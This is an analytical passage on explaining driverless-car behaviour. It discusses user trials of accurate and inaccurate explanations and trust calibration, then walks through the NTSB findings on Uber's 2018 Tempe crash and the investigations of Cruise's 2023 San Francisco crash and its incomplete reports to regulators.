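### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when a driverless car drives well but gives bad explanations. They showed 232 people in the United States short videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions, with the same driving but different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation gave the pedestrian as the reason. The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. The third also gave the wrong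 action, merging right.

| Response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

When the system wrongly described its action as one that would have caused an accident, satisfaction and confidence each fell by almost half a point more than with other wrong descriptions.

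People may have been reasonable to lose confidence in the car's driving, although the driving had not changed and their reaction surprised Kaufman and colleagues. If the explanation faithfully reports what the car perceived, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence that the car confuses the two and may predict their movements badly on another day. If a separate language model wrote the explanation, as one did for the robot guide dog, the mistake may have no bearing on the driving. The participants could not tell which was the case.

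The effect may be smaller on a real journey. Participants saw each scene three times, which made the errors easy to notice, and a real passenger may not be watching the road. The trial also had no condition without explanations, so it does not show whether accurate explanations were better than none.

Designers could avoid some errors in a car's explanations by using vaguer words. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the explanations used "vehicle" for everything from a bicycle to a van and "road users" for pedestrians. On the other two rides, they used specific terms, and something was misidentified in 1 of 22 explanations on one and 12 of 24 on the other. None of these errors affected the driving.

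Passengers' anxiety, on a seven-point scale, averaged 2.81 with vague explanations, 2.79 with specific ones that were nearly all correct, and 3.93 when half of the specific ones were wrong. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but the results don't support this. Feelings of safety averaged 4.89 with vague explanations and 4.93 with accurate, specific ones.

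A company could keep passengers calm by having the car say "vehicle" instead of "cyclist". The explanation would be true and easy to understand, but it would conceal whether the car can tell a cyclist from a van. So even a true description can be too abstract for someone who needs to judge how far to trust the car.

### When people should trust a machine less

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a machine is in the current situation, so an explanation that reveals a fault should lower trust. Kenny and colleagues' safety driver, for example, rightly became more cautious after noticing that the car's planner barely registered cyclists. Similarly, a passenger who becomes anxious about a car that misidentifies half of what it mentions may be judging it correctly.

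One can measure calibration by how much more often people rely on a machine when it is right than when it is wrong:

D = P(rely | right) − P(rely | wrong).

An explanation that raises both probabilities equally makes people more trusting but leaves D unchanged. Suppose two driverless cars both slow down for a person at a marked crossing. Car A responds to the person, while car B responds only to the painted stripes. Participants watch both cars, read one kind of explanation, and say whether they would step out in front of each car on a road with no stripes. The following figures are invented.

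| What participants read | Would step out in front of car A | Would step out in front of car B | Average | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "I slow down for pedestrians", for both cars | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| The true reason for each car | 80% | 10% | 45% | 0.7 |

If researchers reported only average trust, the true explanations would rank last, even though only they keep people from walking in front of car B.

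None of the trials described here was designed to measure D. The table below shows what they did measure.

| Trial | Liking | Trust | Feeling of understanding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot and rescue drone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traffic pictures and quiz | Yes | Yes | Only as part of liking | Yes |
| Medicine bottles | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong explanations of good driving | Yes | Yes | No | No |
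| Virtual-reality rides | No | Only related feelings, such as safety | No | No |

People were less confident after full explanations, which looks like a drawback because Winikoff's robot and drone behaved sensibly in every scenario. The scenarios included no faulty robot for comparison, so we don't know whether the same kind of explanation would have helped people notice a fault.

Edmonds and colleagues came closer to testing calibration. Their participants had seen the robot fail, and its successes had been counted over 31 attempts at each bottle. The researchers could have compared each group's trust ratings with the robot's actual success rate, but they compared the groups only with one another.

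A trial of calibrated trust would need a machine that is sometimes wrong and explanations that are faithful to how it works. Participants would have to decide whether to rely on the machine before they learned the outcome, and one group would get no explanations. The trial should also run for several rounds, since Rosenthal and Carter found that the effect of an explanation can fade as people watch the robot.

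### The missing comparison with people

Few trials compare a robot's explanation with a person's explanation of the same act, and none of those described here did. They found that explanations of machines sometimes help very little, but did not test whether explanations of people would help more. People might not have trusted a human cook who said "I have a spatula" either. The claim that robots are harder to explain therefore still depends mainly on the argument about translating costs and weights into reasons.

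Researchers could test the claim directly by having a person and a robot open the same safety cap and each explain an odd movement, then asking listeners to predict what each would do with another bottle. The person's explanation would not necessarily help listeners more than the robot's. Participants in a study by Johansson and colleagues readily explained choices they had never made, and such explanations would be little help in predicting their next choices.

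The researchers would also need to record how much effort went into each explanation, since a programmer might have spent weeks working out how to describe what the robot was doing, while the person just answered the question.

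## What crash investigations show about explaining a machine

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any marked crossing. She died at the scene. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Both the software and the employee failed to respond to the pedestrian, and the same investigators had to explain both failures. Their work allows a comparison, though not a controlled one, between explaining a person and explaining a machine.

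The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the car's log, the design of its software and the supervisor's behaviour.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and tracked her until the crash. The table shows how it labelled her and the path it predicted for her. "Other" means an unknown object.

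| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
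| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and it registered an emergency. It suppressed braking for one second, then sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. The supervisor turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

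### Why the software did not expect her to cross

Uber's software worked through the usual chain of perception, prediction and planning. To predict where an object would go, it combined a goal, which depended on the object's label, with the object's past positions. If ℓ is the current label, g(ℓ) the goal for that label, and xₜ the object's position at time t, one can write the prediction as

F(g(ℓ), xₛ, …, xₜ),

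where s is the moment at which the object received its current label. The software discarded all positions from before s. Whenever the woman's label changed, s became equal to t and only one position was left. Nobody can work out a speed from a single position, so the software treated her as a new object that was standing still.

The goals did not help either:

- The software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. When one of these labels lasted long enough, it predicted that she would move parallel to the car.
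- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a marked crossing had no goal, although the software might predict a path from the person's speed if the label stayed the same.

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept losing the evidence of this.

Uber had also limited how the car could respond to an emergency, which it defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software would first suppress braking for one second, without warning the supervisor, so that it could check the hazard or the supervisor could take over. It would then brake up to its limits if this could prevent the collision. If not, it would sound the alarm and slow gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.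 Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

The second of suppressed braking may explain less of the crash than it seems to, though it is easy to understand and sounds damning. A rough calculation from the recorded speed suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its own limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The larger failure was that the software had not predicted a collision in the four seconds before that.

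Uber later changed all of these rules and simulated the crash with newer software. The simulated car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and stopped in time. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much each rule contributed to the crash, because Uber had changed several things at once.

### Testing everyday sentences against the log

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so "It did not see her", an obvious one-sentence explanation of the crash, is false. Someone who believed it would recommend better sensors or brighter street lights. The forward camera video could easily encourage this mistake, because she becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the crash. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that people could see much better there than the video suggests.

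"It did not know she was a person" is a more accurate explanation. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, so the sentence is true if knowing means applying the right label. But it wrongly suggests that the right label would have been enough. The software would not have assigned a goal to a pedestrian crossing at that spot, and it could predict her path from her speed only if her label stayed the same. A human driver would probably slow down for a shape moving across the road without knowing what it was.

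The system labelled her a bicycle for a little over two of the 5.6 seconds, which was reasonable for someone pushing one. The trouble came largely from the label changing, so it is misleading to say "It thought she was a bicycle", which describes a settled belief.

The car slowed from 44.8 mph about four seconds before impact to 40.5 mph when the alarm sounded. It was slowing to turn right at the next junction, a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. The explanation "It was slowing down for her, but too late" also fits these speeds very well, and an investigator who had only the speeds could have given it in good faith.

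Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had not identified a need to brake. It then applied the same fixed rule it used in every emergency. "It decided not to brake" is partly true of those last 1.2 seconds, but to most listeners it would suggest that the car weighed the woman's safety against something else.

A better explanation in ordinary words would be, "The car noticed something ahead, but it kept changing its mind about what it was, and each time it forgot how the thing had been moving." Each mental term has a counterpart in the software. "Noticed" refers to the radar detection, "changing its mind" to the changing labels, and "forgot" to the discarded positions. A listener could use the sentence to predict that the car might have the same trouble with a person pushing a pram. Somebody had to study both the log and the design of the software to write this short explanation.

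The NTSB's account also does not explain the labels themselves. At one point it attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crossing. But its description of the software implies that the system could recognise pedestrians away from crossings and just didn't assign them a goal. Neither passage explains why the perception software classified a woman with a bicycle as "vehicle" and then as "other".

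### The supervisor

The supervisor's failure is much easier to describe, and readers need no definitions to understand it. She was looking at her phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash.

But establishing this took a lot of work. Investigators analysed video from a camera facing the supervisor and found that she had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She told them that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the tablet for reporting software problems. But the tablet's data showed no activity at that time, and records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

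The NTSB could not rely only on the person's own account of why she had acted as she did, so it checked her answer against recordings, much as an engineer would check a robot's explanation against its log. It also drew on research into automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. Complacency is part of the causal history of her behaviour, but she probably would not have mentioned it herself.

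The report gives several pages each to the supervisor and the software, so length is a poor measure of how hard each was to explain. Readers have to learn what a goal, a tracking history and "action suppression" are before the explanation of the software makes sense. The pages about the supervisor mostly present evidence for something readers already understand.

The official statement of the probable cause lists the supervisor's distraction first, then Uber's poor management of risk and of its supervisors, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It does not mention labels or discarded positions. These are sensible choices for an agency that makes recommendations to companies and governments, but an engineer repairing the software would have chosen other causes from the same report.

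### How far one case can go

The Tempe report is good evidence that people can explain a machine's mistake faithfully and in ordinary words. It is weaker evidence about how difficult this usually is, because the NTSB spent 20 months investigating one fatal crash, and few odd manoeuvres will get such attention. Uber's software also stored named labels and predicted paths. A controller that goes directly from images to steering might not have recorded any labels for investigators to put in the table.

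The investigators also depended on Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which contains the technical findings, lists an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for the project and a director from Volvo as members of the group responsible for it. Uber supplied the summary of the log and a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB could compare the recorded speeds with those in Volvo's equipment, but that equipment had not recorded how Uber's software labelled the woman.

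### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

Five years later, a driverless taxi in San Francisco failed in a different way. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of the taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath.

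Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why. According to Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) published with parts blacked out, the software chose its response to a collision partly by the location of the impact, which it worked out from its latest information about where nearby objects had been. The laser scanners detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from detecting this.

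After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent therefore concluded that the software's unsteady classification of the woman had not contributed to the car's decision to move. "It did not know she was a person" would again be a poor explanation, but for a different reason.

The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software registered as a fault. It would therefore also be wrong to say, "It stopped when it noticed her underneath." One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, points out that the car could have dragged her up to 100 feet if it had not registered the fault.

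### Could the car have avoided her?

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, re-examines the same evidence and disputes some of the conclusions of Cruise's consultants, Exponent. Exponent says that the taxi hit the woman because the Nissan threw her into its path, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. Koopman replies that the taxi had time to stop.

They are partly answering different contrastive questions. Exponent has a good case if the car is compared with a human driver. The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent estimates that people need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Its case is weaker if the car is compared with what a computer could have done. By Exponent's own calculation, the car would have missed her completely if it had sent a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact,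 but it sent one only 0.25 seconds before.

To brake at 0.78 seconds, the software would still have had to respond the instant she landed. Koopman's argument is stronger if it starts from the first collision, when the Nissan hit her in full view of the taxi's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Exponent suggests that the taxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds.

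The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. Koopman also notes that the taxi had more than doubled its speed while she was walking across its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crossing.

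Koopman criticises Exponent for changing its standard of comparison, treating the car sometimes as a superior driver and sometimes as an ordinary one in a difficult situation. Any explanation of a machine's failure carries this risk, because whoever chooses the comparison can make the failure look avoidable or unavoidable, even if all the facts are correct.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's first accounts to its regulators left out the dragging, even though people can understand that the car moved again with the pedestrian underneath without knowing anything about impact detection or lane maps.

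Cruise later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate what had happened inside the company. The firm's report, which Cruise published together with Exponent's, describes how employees learned the facts gradually. Just after midnight, staff drafted a note for journalists that said the car had stopped immediately after the impact, not yet knowing that this was wrong. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and more than 100 employees knew this before the company's meetings with officials later that day.

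In those meetings, staff planned to show a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", as Cruise put it in a public statement. They expected officials to ask about anything that needed explaining. But in three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. City police, fire and transport officials did see the whole video and discussed the dragging.

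Even with a perfect connection, playing the video would have been a bad way to explain the crash. It showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging was visible in one of them. Officials would have had to find the right view, notice the second movement and work out what it meant. Cruise left them to find and select the causes themselves, although its own staff had already done so.

The video does not explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes what Cruise sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's form asked for details of what happened after the crash, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. Cruise omitted it again in a report ten days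 after the crash, although it had by then given NHTSA a copy of the full video.

Quinn Emanuel attributed the omissions to poor leadership and a preoccupation with showing that the Nissan had caused the accident, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The admission deserves more weight on the question of intent than the law firm's earlier finding.

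There are other reasons to read the company's reports with care. Smith (2024) observes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The firm interviewed no regulators. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, documents and staff, and did not have time to examine every relevant part of the software. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The technical findings are still useful, particularly those that count against the company that paid for them, such as the finding about the side impact.

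### A hypothetical freeway closure

An everyday description of what a car did can be true without identifying the cause. Suppose a driverless car enters a stretch of freeway closed for construction, then tries to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

The description "the car ignored the police" fits several faults. The software might have failed to detect the patrol cars, or it might have classified them as ordinary stopped traffic and planned a way round them. It might also have recognised a police roadblock but had no rule for handling it. Each fault would need a different repair, and nobody could tell from watching the car which one had occurred.

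### What a machine has to record

Ordinary crash recorders would not have been enough to explain the Tempe or San Francisco crashes. Volvo's equipment in the Tempe car stored 8 to 15 seconds of data, mostly about the car's movement and its safety restraints. The module for Volvo's collision-avoidance systems had recorded nothing about those systems, because they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. An investigator with only this equipment could have learned how fast the car was going but not why it failed to brake.

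The table lists some of the records that investigators needed and what they learned from them.

| Record | What investigators learned |
|---|---|
| Labels and predicted paths, with times | The Tempe car had detected the woman but did not expect her to cross |
| Planned movements | The Tempe car was slowing down for a turn |
| Original camera and laser data | The front of the Cruise car hit the woman, although the software registered a side impact |
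| The map in use | The Cruise car was already in the outermost lane |
| Video of the supervisor and data from the tablet | The Tempe supervisor was not using the tablet |

A recorder therefore has to keep the original sensor data as well as the software's conclusions. If Cruise's car had stored only its conclusions, the log would have shown a side impact and a correct response to it. Investigators also need the design of the software, because a log entry that reads "stationary" doesn't show that relabelling the object had erased its history. For a learned controller, they would probably want a copy of the network to rerun on edited scenes.

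Someone also has to look at the record. Cruise's full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but its system didn't alert staff until the rest of the car's data had finished uploading at 6:28 a.m. Koopman found that contractors who monitored the car remotely had connected to it within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. Yet the crisis team had to work out for itself, early the next morning, that the car had dragged her. Cruise had a playbook for such incidents, but at least one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had not followed it.

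In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a general recorder for robots. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store what a robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots.

The engineering association IEEE published a broader standard, IEEE 7001, in the same year. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A designer can therefore aim for a high level for investigators, who need detailed records, and give users simpler explanations. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

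Cruise already had a recording of the dragging, so better recorders would have made little difference to what it first told its regulators. Omitting the dragging was an offence because a federal rule required a written description of what happened after the crash.
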